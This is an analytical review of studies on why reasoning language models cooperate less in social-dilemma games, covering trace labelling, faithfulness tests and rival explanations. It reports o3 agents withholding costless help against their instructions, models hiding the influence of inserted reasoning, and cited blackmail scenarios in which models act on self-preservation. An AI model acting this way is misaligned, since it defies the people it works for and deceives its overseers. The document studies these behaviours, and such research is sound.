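Some of the gap between cooperators and defectors on the free-riding label exists by definition. The label means deliberately contributing little in order to benefit from others, so an agent that contributes all 20 tokens can hardly receive it. The Nash equilibrium label also covers any reference to rational self-interest, so a trace can receive it without mentioning an equilibrium.

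The labelling model may also infer the motive from the agent's choice. Explanations often include the number of tokens the agent will contribute, and a contribution of zero suggests a selfish motive. Researchers could test for this by deleting the decision from each explanation and labelling the rest again. GPT-4o also played in this study, so it labelled some of its own explanations.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked labels manually and cite earlier studies in which models and people labelled text similarly. But overall agreement can be high even when the model applies one label badly. If people find free-riding in 4 of 100 traces and the model finds it in none, they agree on 96 traces, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0. Researchers should report kappa for each label.

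The labelled text also may not be the reasoning that led to the choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues labelled a short explanation that each agent wrote just before stating its decision. Llama and GPT-4o wrote no other reasoning. But o1-mini had already reasoned in a trace that OpenAI doesn't show to users, so it may have chosen before writing the explanation. Agents also saw their own explanations from the last five rounds, so a reason could recur because an agent copied it.

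### Cooperators and defectors both appeal to their payoffs

This table shows the percentage of explanations for contribution decisions that contained each reason. The cooperative groups are from the four non-reasoning models, and the defecting groups are from o1-mini.

| Reason | Cooperative groups | Defecting groups | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative arguments | 91.5 | 28.1 | 63.4 |
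| Nash equilibrium | 3.6 | 35.9 | 32.3 |
| Free-riding | 0.1 | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Any economic reason | 86.4 | 92.0 | 5.6 |

The first three gaps are large, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends less on general reasoning ability than on a prosocial way of thinking. However, the defecting column contains only one model, o1-mini. The gaps therefore show only that o1-mini explains itself differently from four other models, which could be due to OpenAI's training or to writing style.

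The labels may also add little to what the contributions already show. o1-mini contributed more than 5 tokens in about 31% of its decisions and gave a cooperative argument in 28% of its explanations, and these may be mostly the same decisions.

The last row of the table is the most informative, because economic reasons are nearly as common among cooperators as among defectors. When agents chose which group to join, both shares were 94.5%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote similarly worded explanations for opposite choices. Llama contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", while o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

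o1-mini's claim is correct for a single round in the group without sanctions. Llama's is doubtful, since contributing 20 tokens costs an agent 15.4 unless the others reward it. Llama did mention that its contribution might influence rewards, but a model can also cooperate because it has the payoffs wrong, and a label for payoff maximization wouldn't reveal that.

The paper also gives figures for payoff maximization alone, 84.5% for cooperators and 50.7% for o1-mini, which would mean that cooperators appealed to their payoffs more often than o1-mini did. The o1-mini figure is unreliable because it has no confidence interval and the same value appears for a different set of models. The paper also reports risk aversion alone in 20.8% of o1-mini's explanations, although all the risk-related reasons together appear in only 6.3%. The totals for each family are safer to use.

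Tewolde and colleagues adapted this method to *CoopEval*, with GPT-5.2 as the labelling model. Their 15 categories are:

- **The model's own payoff and strategy:** individual utility maximization, strategic equilibrium focus, influencing other players, competitiveness, and choosing a strategy that others can easily read.
- **Other players:** social welfare, inequity aversion, reciprocity, trust and social norms.
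- **Uncertainty:** uncertainty about the other player, risk aversion, exploring untried strategies, and misunderstanding the rules.
- **Mixed reasoning:** reasoning that combines several aspects of the decision.

The grouping here is only for convenience, since the study treats them as 15 separate categories.

In the one-shot dilemmas, the only explanations that argued for cooperating, such as by appealing to trust or social welfare, were a few from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to reward cooperation, such as by repeating the game or letting players agree on payments. Models cooperated more, but their most common reasons, even for cooperating, were still individual utility maximization and equilibrium reasoning. They almost never cited inequity aversion or social norms.

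A model can give the same reason for defecting and for cooperating. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model that maximizes only its own score should defect. In the repeated version, each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Against a partner who cooperates until somebody defects, cooperating earns more expected points than defecting when that chance is above 50%, so the same model should cooperate. It could justify both choices with the sentence "this maximizes my expected points".

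So a model that writes like a rational actor isn't necessarily uncooperative. Its wording also depends on the prompt. *CoopEval* tells models to maximize points, which encourages them to explain their choices in terms of points. The sanctioning game had no such instruction, but its prompt asked agents choosing a group to "reason deeply about the best strategy", which may also encourage strategic language.

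Models can misuse game-theory terms as well as use them to justify selfish play. Affonso quotes GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma: "Given the opponent's repeated defections, the dominant strategy is to defect." Whether a strategy is dominant doesn't depend on the opponent's past defections, and defection isn't dominant in a repeated game. Defecting against a persistent defector is still sensible, but not because it is dominant. A tester who labels appeals to dominance should also record whether each one is true in the game being played.

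### Wording that changes in the last round

Traces can be more informative when researchers compare the same model at different points in a game. In Affonso's ten-round games, where the models are told the number of rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, but never in the tenth. The Gemini 3 models' wording changed at the same point. They often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" until round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect".

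Affonso compares this with a known game theory result in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperating while that benefits it, then exploits the reputation in the final round. On this reading, the earlier references to trust were about the gains trust could bring. The last round of a game with a known end is much like a one-shot game, so this fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning.

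A reader could not tell this strategy from concern for the partner by looking only at the first nine rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, and its traces still referred to fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training made cooperation an aim in itself, but accepts that the models may simply not use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round back to the first. For both models, the choice in the last round is better evidence of motive than the wording of the traces in earlier rounds.

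The wording result also comes from a simple method, counting how often words occur, which Affonso acknowledges can miss deeper meaning. For example, "I will not defect" and "I will defect" both contain the word "defect". When a model defects in every final round, it may also use the word more often only because it is stating its choice.

### When the decision forms

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it omits some of the reasons for a choice, even if it caused that choice. It can also be unfaithful because it gives sound reasons that had no effect, as when the model had already reached its answer.

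Liu and colleagues ran experiments in which they allowed or forbade reasoning. The results showed that a reasoning trace can affect a model's choice, but did not show when the model makes its decision.

Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs play 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five simple programs. After each sentence of the model's reasoning trace, they asked it what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability of each answer.

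The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice did. The belief settled at a median of 29% of the way through the trace against a program that always defected, 40% against one that always cooperated, and 88% against one that copied the model's last move. The choice settled at a median of 98%.

In one round against the program that always cooperated, the model reread the history several times before concluding that its opponent had never defected. Within about five more sentences, it switched to defecting. The conclusion about the opponent's history mattered a great deal, but it would not clearly fit any label in a list of motives.

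False beliefs also led to defection. The best response to the copying program is to cooperate, but as defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook it for a program that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification of the copying program was wrong, the model had identified it correctly earlier in the trace. A reader who saw only the final payoff calculation might mistake this error for selfishness.

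In another task, the choice formed much earlier. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They stopped the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction. Its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in words, the preference settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

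The 98% and 49% figures are not directly comparable. Okcu and colleagues required only that the top-ranked move stay the same, while Chaipat and colleagues appear to have required the probabilities to stop changing, which takes longer. The models and tasks also differ. Together, the two results suggest that how much of a trace is written after the decision varies with the situation, so a tester can't assume that the last reason a model gives before its choice determined that choice.

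### Editing a trace to test its effect

To find out whether a reason causes a choice, researchers can change the reason and see whether the choice changes. Chaipat and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the later sentences shifted. They used the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each possible next word with one version of the trace, q is its probability with the other, and the sum runs over all the words. D is 0 if the deletion leaves these probabilities unchanged. If it changed them from 90% "defect" and 10% "cooperate" to 50% each, D would be 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37.

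This identifies the sentences that later text depends on. But the rest of the original trace stays in place, so the measure doesn't show what the model would have written or chosen without the deleted sentence.

Other researchers inserted new reasoning into the trace, mostly in tasks that aren't social dilemmas. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), models chose between two actions in a simulated household. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model followed it in 81.75% of 400 cases, compared with 28.25% after training meant to improve its judgement.

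The trained model was also tested with no rationale. Its accuracy was 86.50% with its own reasoning, 80.75% with none, and 50.75% with the wrong rationale. Removing its reasoning lowered accuracy by under 6 points, while inserting the wrong rationale lowered it by nearly 36. A model can therefore be easy to steer through its trace and still not need one for most of its choices. Tests that insert reasoning measure how much the text can influence a choice, which may be much more than it normally does.

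Okcu and colleagues likewise found that when they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints at the start of a trace so that the model would continue as if it had written them. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge their influence. Asking a model why it defected is therefore a poor way to check its trace.

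However, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that some edits to a model's reasoning barely affect its choices. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing, inserting sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had effects close to zero. These sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. When the model itself generated a different sentence at the same point, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail or whistleblowing disappeared completely.

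The two sets of results may differ because Okcu and colleagues made the model choose immediately after the edit, so it had no chance to correct the transplanted reasoning. A model that keeps writing can recover from a sentence that doesn't fit. A large effect may therefore show only that the model had no time to reconsider, while an edit may have no effect simply because the inserted sentence was out of place.

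*Thought Branches* also found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the choice, whichever way the researchers edited them. A labelling model would still mark such a sentence as a motive. "I should maximize my own payoff" might also have little effect on the choice in a public goods game, but results from a blackmail scenario don't show whether it does.

A motive may also be missing from the text. Chaipat and colleagues estimated which words the activity in a model's inner layers was pushing it towards. They report that ideas such as fear of exploitation or punishment were present there even when the trace omitted them. If so, labels based on the trace can miss motives. But detecting an idea inside a model doesn't show that it drives the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues edited internal activity that carried information about the task, they gained only limited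 control over the model's moves.

The deletion experiment comes closest to testing these questions in a social dilemma, but it measured changes in predicted text, not in choices. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a more direct design for agents in general. The researchers replace one step with a step that contradicts it, let the agent write the rest again, and compare the final answers. In a game, a tester could combine this with the resampling in *Thought Branches*:

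1. Collect traces that end in defection, and find the sentence with the reason of interest, such as an appeal to the dominant strategy.
2. Cut each trace just before that sentence and have the model finish it 100 times.
3. Separate the new endings that contain the reason anywhere from those that don't, and compare how often each group defects.

Suppose 60 of the 100 endings appeal to the dominant strategy, and 54 of those 60 (90%) defect. If 35 of the other 40 (about 88%) also defect, the appeal makes little difference to the choice. If only 10 of them (25%) defect, the choice probably depends on the appeal. The tester would need to repeat this with many traces and in a game where defection isn't dominant, since an appeal to dominance there would be a mistake.

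For this test, the tester must be able to read a model's full trace and restart it partway through. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 allow this, but o1-mini does not, and all the evidence about defecting groups in the sanctioning game comes from o1-mini's explanations.

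## Deciding between the explanations

Models cite payoffs whether they cooperate or defect, so their stated reasons alone can't show why reasoning changes what they do. Situations where the rival explanations predict different choices are more useful.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Under the textbook rationality explanation, reasoning leads a model to recognise a game and give the standard game-theory solution. Tewolde and colleagues state that rational players in their one-shot dilemmas should defect unless some mechanism is added. If this explanation is right, reasoning should move a model towards the equilibrium in famous games and have a weaker or less predictable effect in games that look unfamiliar.

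Under the payoff-maximization explanation, reasoning makes a model better at pursuing its own score, whether or not anyone told it to. Such a model defects only when defecting raises its total score, so it cooperates in a harmony game, and in a repeated game if its partner responds to what it does.

A third explanation is that reasoning weakens the prosocial default. Li and Shirado describe their results as "calculated greed", in which deliberation replaces spontaneous giving. If so, reasoning should make models less generous in general, even when giving only slightly lowers their own payoff.

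The last explanation is short-sighted reasoning. A model compares the payoffs of the current round, finds that defecting gives the higher one, and stops before it considers later rounds. If this is right, more or better reasoning should restore cooperation in games where cooperating gives a higher payoff in the long run.

| Situation | Textbook rationality | Payoff maximization | Weaker prosocial default | Short-sighted reasoning |
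|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous one-shot dilemma | Defects | Defects | Cooperates less | Defects |
| Same payoffs, unfamiliar labels | Defects less reliably | Defects | Cooperates less | Defects |
| Dictator game | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Gives less | No clear prediction |
| Help that costs the helper nothing | No clear prediction | Has no reason to refuse | Helps less | Has no reason to refuse |
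| Long repeated dilemma, responsive partner | Defects if it applies the one-shot answer | Cooperates | Cooperates less | Defects and earns less |
| More or better reasoning | Moves closer to the standard answer | Earns more | Cooperates still less | Cooperates again where it pays |

All four explanations predict less cooperation in the famous one-shot dilemma, so results like 95 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 16 out of 100 for o1 can't distinguish between them. More than one explanation can also be true at the same time. For example, a model that applies the one-shot answer to a repeated game is both following the textbook and being short-sighted.

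Tewolde and colleagues also make an exception for "meta-reasoning", which matters because most experiments pair a model with copies of itself. If a player knows that its partner will make the same choice it does, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation gives it a higher payoff. A prompt that reveals the partner's identity could therefore lead a payoff maximizer to cooperate even in a one-shot game.

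### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built an environment in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model work as agents for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes.

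An agent keeps any piece it sends and earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so sending doesn't change its payoff. The prompt tells every agent to maximize the system's overall revenue and cooperate with the others.

Agents do best with a simple policy of asking every holder for what they need, sending whatever others request, and submitting each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in ten two-round cycles. A program that followed this policy finished 204.

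Agents may score low because they are unwilling to help or because they are incompetent. To tell which, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition the system sends all the requests and the agents still have to answer them, and in the other the system answers all the requests and the agents only have to ask and submit. The first three columns of numbers show tasks finished as a percentage of the program's 204. The last shows the share of agents' "private thoughts" that contained withholding or bargaining language.

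| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Thoughts with such language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
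| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini scored above 92% when the system answered requests for them, so they knew how to ask and submit. They scored below 19% when they had to answer themselves, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that they were withholding information. Other models failed through incompetence. GPT-4.1-mini submitted only 11% of the tasks for which it held every piece, and automatic answers hardly helped it. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting.

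The private thoughts come from a field in each agent's reply. Yadav and colleagues collected 8,807 of them from 45 runs and searched them for phrases such as "leverage", "withhold" and "prioritize my task". They found 373 instances of leverage and bargaining language in o3's thoughts, including "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." The task has no market or price for information, but o3 treated sharing it as a trade.

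Such withholding is hard to reconcile with pure payoff maximization. A model that cares only about its own revenue gains nothing by refusing, so it should be indifferent, and the instruction to maximize the group's revenue should then lead it to share. Refusing also left everyone worse off. Each o3 agent finished 3.4 tasks on average, compared with 16 for each Gemini 2.5 Pro agent.

One could still argue that o3 was maximizing its payoff and held information back to get other agents to send theirs. This makes sense if the others share only in exchange for information, and each of the ten copies of o3 may have expected the others to do so. On this account, o3 was pursuing its own score but misunderstood the game.

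Yadav and colleagues also tried paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. o3's output nearly tripled, from 34.4 tasks to 100, so it clearly responds to its own payoff. But it still answered only 68.6% of requests, up from 60.1%, whereas a strict payoff maximizer would have answered them all, since every answer now earned money.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. When nothing was automated, it answered 94.6% of requests according to the main results, but 70.5% according to an appendix. Its score fell by two thirds when the system began sending requests on its behalf, which refusal alone doesn't explain. It also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks it could have finished, down from 95.4%, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Its thoughts contain almost no language about withholding.

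The thoughts are imperfect evidence of a model's reasons. Yadav and colleagues describe them as reasoning that comes before the actions, but the sample reply in their prompt lists the actions first, so a thought may justify a choice already made. A search for "withhold" would also match a thought that argues against withholding.

The study also doesn't show that reasoning causes withholding, because it never compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, did best, and the three models that Yadav and colleagues call uncooperative all come from OpenAI. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports a similar split in a simulated society. o1-mini and o3-mini put their own interest first by default, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models pursued the collective good, even when this left them worse off. Qwen2.5-7B, a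 non-reasoning model, behaved like o1-mini and o3-mini. The developer's training may therefore matter more than whether the model reasons.

### A cooperative default tied to words

If reasoning weakens a prosocial default, researchers should be able to find that default inside a model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for it in four non-reasoning models. Copies of each model played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and its partner got none.

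The models answered with one word, thought step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), or could reason privately before answering. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report how far play was from the Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate equally often, half that distance is approximately the cooperation rate (%).

| Model | One-word answer | Step by step | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
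| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 15 | 67 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered cooperation by 78 points or more in each of the three larger models, compared with the same model without it. But all four models cooperated more when the prompt said they could reason privately than when it told them to think step by step, so the size of the fall depends partly on how the prompt asks for reasoning. The runs also varied a great deal.

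The fall in cooperation also lowered Llama-3-70B's payoff by about 100 points, although the prompt told each model to maximize its cumulative payoff "over many rounds". Fifty rounds of mutual cooperation earn a player 150 points, while fifty rounds of mutual defection earn 50. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count the defection as equilibrium play because it matches the one-shot equilibrium, but lasting cooperation can also be an equilibrium in a repeated game with no announced end. The result therefore fits textbook rationality and short-sighted reasoning better than payoff maximization.

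The textbook answer was also in the prompt, which named the game and stated that the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed that statement and found that the models' one-word answers hardly changed, but they did not repeat the test with step-by-step reasoning, which gives a model more opportunity to use the statement.

#### Evidence from inside the models

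The logit lens turns a language model's internal state after each of its processing layers into a provisional answer. In Llama-3-8B, these answers favoured defection through roughly the first three quarters of the 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then climbed to 95% near the end, and the final layer reduced it to 39%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late surge a cooperative override. In the larger models the probability rose to 97%, but it ended at 82% in Llama-3-70B and 59% in Qwen2.5-72B.

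They then tested whether they could control the choice by setting the strength of one pattern of internal activity in Llama-3-8B to 20 different values at a single layer. As the strength increased, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%.

The surge also appears in the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training. It is stronger there, at about 99%, and the final layer doesn't reduce it. In this model, at least, a cooperative tendency was already present after training on ordinary text, and instruction training held it back. Li and Shirado had suspected instead that training models to be agreeable created the prosocial default.

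These findings support the idea of a default that competes with equilibrium play, but they don't show that reasoning weakens that default. The researchers took their readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading but defected in practically every round when prompted to think step by step, which contradicts their report that the models' final readings match how much each cooperates under that prompt. The control experiment also used only Llama-3-8B, which rarely cooperates in this game. When they repeated the search for the pattern with new prompts, they found a different pattern that had little effect on the model's choice.

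#### Changing the labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed how the game looked without changing its structure. Their prompts asked for one-word answers. When they relabelled the actions "Circle" and "Square" and removed the game's name, the larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six new dilemmas they wrote with random payoffs and neutral labels, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

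Llama-3-8B changed in the opposite direction. It cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, in about half when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, and in every round when the researchers also rescaled the payoffs without altering the incentives. It seems to have defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma. Textbook rationality also predicts defection, but the model defected without reasoning.

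So how the game was presented affected the models' choices more than its payoffs did. Removing the cooperative words also did not make the models good strategists. Across 48 random games of several kinds, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of them and Llama-3-70B in none.

Words such as "Cooperate" can't fully explain why models cooperate by default, because GPT-4o still contributed in 96% of trials when Li and Shirado labelled the choices "Option A" and "Option B". The relabelled games don't test the prediction that reasoning has less effect in an unfamiliar game, because the models did not reason in them.

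### What training contributes

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on economics problems changes how a model plays games. They took a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and taught it to imitate 868 worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 questions, rewarding correct answers in the required format. The questions covered game theory and other topics, but the model never played against anyone during training.

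Copies of the model then played each of ten games 20 times. The share of outcomes that were Nash equilibria rose from 59% before the economics training to 63% after imitation and 69% after reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a general tendency to look for equilibria.

Two of the ten games account for about three quarters of the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model reached the equilibrium in 19 of 20 trials before the training and in all 20 after it, so this game provides almost no evidence about whether the training reduced cooperation. The measure also counts both equilibria of a stag hunt as successes, so a higher score there could mean more cooperation.

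The gap between two existing models was larger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, reached an equilibrium in 35% of trials, compared with 59% for the reasoning model that Zhou and colleagues started from. Nearly all of that gap came from games in which players move in turn, where Qwen reached an equilibrium in 32% of trials and the reasoning model in 79%. When players moved at the same time, the rates were 37% and 39%. These results are consistent with the reasoning model having learned to work through sequences of moves, but the two models may differ in other ways.

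The study shows that training on textbook problems can make models play more as textbooks prescribe, which is the best evidence that training causes textbook rationality. But the problems taught game theory directly, so the study can't show what training on other subjects does.

Training can also aim for selfishness directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one model on choices generated from a formula that gave weight only to the player's own payoff. That model maximized its payoff in most scenarios. However, it still always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting would have given it a higher payoff according to its stated beliefs about its partner.

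#### Before and after post-training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven open models: the pretrained version, a version trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. The models wrote a short rationale before each choice, and copies of each version played for 200 rounds. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered average cooperation by 1 point in the pretrained versions, 8 points after training on examples, and 11 points after the last stage. Most of the extra decline appeared before any training on preferences or rewards.

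The pretrained models also cooperated more, but that may not have been generosity. In a three-player donation game, they cooperated about 54% of the time whether donating was worth a lot or a little to the others, which is close to choosing at random. After training on examples, they cooperated 13% to 16% of the time.

The trained models also responded more to the payoffs. In a public goods game, lowering the return on each contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4 reduced contributions by about 3 points in the pretrained models and about 10 points in the trained ones. The larger drop in the trained models supports payoff maximization.

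A separate test in *Coopshift* supports this explanation less. Liu and colleagues gave models the same made-up records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. A payoff maximizer should cooperate more if the game continues. In the public goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time in the last round, where not contributing always pays more, and 73% when another round was almost certain. In a game about sharing a limited resource, they showed restraint 44% of the time in the last round and 59% when another round was almost certain, and the increase was largest in the versions with the most training.

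There is little evidence about how reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the kind most associated with reasoning models, affects social preferences. *Coopshift* includes one suitable model family, DeepSeekMath, whose last version had reinforcement learning on mathematics. But the paper's main results average it with six families that were trained on human or other preferences instead. R1 gave less than V3 in the dictator game, which is consistent with such training making a model less generous, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

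Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model family through seven training stages, and a stage that used reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following raised the models' cooperation in both one-shot and repeated games. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

### Where each explanation stands

Textbook rationality explains why Llama-3-8B defected in the named game and cooperated in the disguised one. But if it were the main effect of reasoning, step-by-step reasoning should also bring models closer to equilibrium in other famous games, and in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's stag hunt it moved all four models further away. The behaviour of Claude models is also hard to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating in one-shot dilemmas with extended thinking on, and Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated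 in a known last round. These models surely know the standard answer, so recognising a game doesn't force a model to play its equilibrium.

The best evidence for payoff maximization is that models respond when the payoffs change. o3 shared more when it earned money by sharing, and the models in *CoopEval* cooperated more when the rules rewarded it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe reasoning models as choosing strategies that are individually rational but harmful to the group. Yet free-riding left the o1-mini agents in that study no better off, and Llama-3-70B lost two thirds of its possible score by reasoning. Payoff maximization is consistent with these results only as a claim about what models aim for, since they often pursue that aim badly.

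In Li and Shirado's dictator game, reasoning models gave less but still gave a good deal, which fits a weaker prosocial default better than outright selfishness. The main difficulty with this explanation is that the default varies so much. Gemini 3 Flash defected without reasoning when its prompt told it to maximize points, and the cooperation that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found largely depended on the labels. A default that disappears when "Cooperate" is renamed "Circle" looks more like a learned association with a word than like generosity.

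The explanation that models reason short-sightedly has its strongest support in repeated games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of training a model on forward-looking reasoning carried over to games it had not trained on, though the training may also have taught the model to cooperate directly. Short-sightedness can't explain why cooperation falls in one-shot dilemmas, because they have no later rounds to consider.

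Better reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, even in repeated games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents who learn about their opponents and respond well to them will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Both mutual defection and sustained cooperation can be such equilibria, so the theory doesn't predict which one a pair of models will reach.

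No single explanation covers all of these findings. A plausible reading is that in one-shot games reasoning weakens a cooperative default and makes the textbook answer more likely, while in repeated games models often fail to look far enough ahead. How much a model changes seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it.

### Experiments that would separate them

1. **Run the free-help task on one model with reasoning on and off.** If the model refuses more requests when it reasons, payoff maximization can't be the whole story, because refusing earns nothing. To separate a weaker default from a mistaken belief that information is for trading, add a version in which the prompt states that nobody can trade.

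2. **Combine the relabelled games with step-by-step reasoning.** If reasoning lowers cooperation as much with "Circle" and "Square" as with "Cooperate" and "Defect", the model doesn't need to recognise the game. A version without the sentence that gives the equilibrium would show whether the model is repeating the prompt.

3. **Vary the chance of another round.** Take Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's payoffs and a partner who cooperates until the model defects. If the chance of another round is 80%, always cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting from the start earns 9. At 20%, they earn 3.75 and 5.25. A payoff maximizer cooperates only at 80%, and a model that has memorised "defect" defects at both. A short-sighted model should defect at both with little reasoning and start cooperating at 80% with more. If reasoning only weakens a default, cooperation should fall at both.

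4. **Test a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.** The dictator game, the free-help task and a disguised one-shot dilemma would show whether the training changes generosity, strategy or both. A matched run that rewards instruction-following would show whether any change comes from the subject of the training or from reinforcement learning itself.

5. **Ask for beliefs as well as choices.** A model that defects because it expects its partner to defect is making a different decision from one that expects cooperation and exploits it. Researchers should ask half of the models for their prediction after the choice, since asking first may change what they choose.

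## Finding where reasoning raises cooperation

In a one-shot dilemma, a model that gets better at working out its own payoff has a reason to defect more. In some other games, a player gets the highest payoff by cooperating. If reasoning makes models better at pursuing their own payoff, it should make them cooperate more in these games.

### Games in which cooperating pays

The simplest case is a harmony game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which two players each invest in a green project or a blue one. Green earns a player 8 points if the other picks green and 7 if the other picks blue. Blue earns 7 points if the other picks green and 3 if the other picks blue. Green earns more in both cases, by 1 point or by 4, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do.

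In a stag hunt, a player has to guess what the partner will do. With the earlier payoffs, hunting the stag together pays 3, hunting it alone pays 0, and hunting a hare always pays 2. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, hunting the stag pays 3q on average, which is more than 2 only when q is above two thirds. Reasoning can help a model see that both players do best with the stag, but it can also lead a cautious model to focus on the risk of hunting it alone. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the stag in tests by Tewolde and colleagues, and step-by-step reasoning moved Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models away from equilibrium.

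The third case is a repeated dilemma with a high enough chance of another round. Suppose again that the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects forever. Let the payoffs be 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If d is the chance of another round, always cooperating earns an expected total of 2/(1 − d), and defecting from the start earns 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when d is one half or more.

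For other payoffs the rule is

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P the payoff for mutual defection. The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once. The bottom adds what the player then loses in each later round. The payoff for cooperating against a defector doesn't appear, because in this comparison the player never cooperates against one.

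The shorter the punishment, the higher the chance of another round, d, must be to sustain cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting once gains 1 point, and each round of mutual defection that follows loses 1. If the partner forgives after three rounds, d must be at least 0.54, and if after two, at least 0.62. One round of punishment is enough only if another round is certain.

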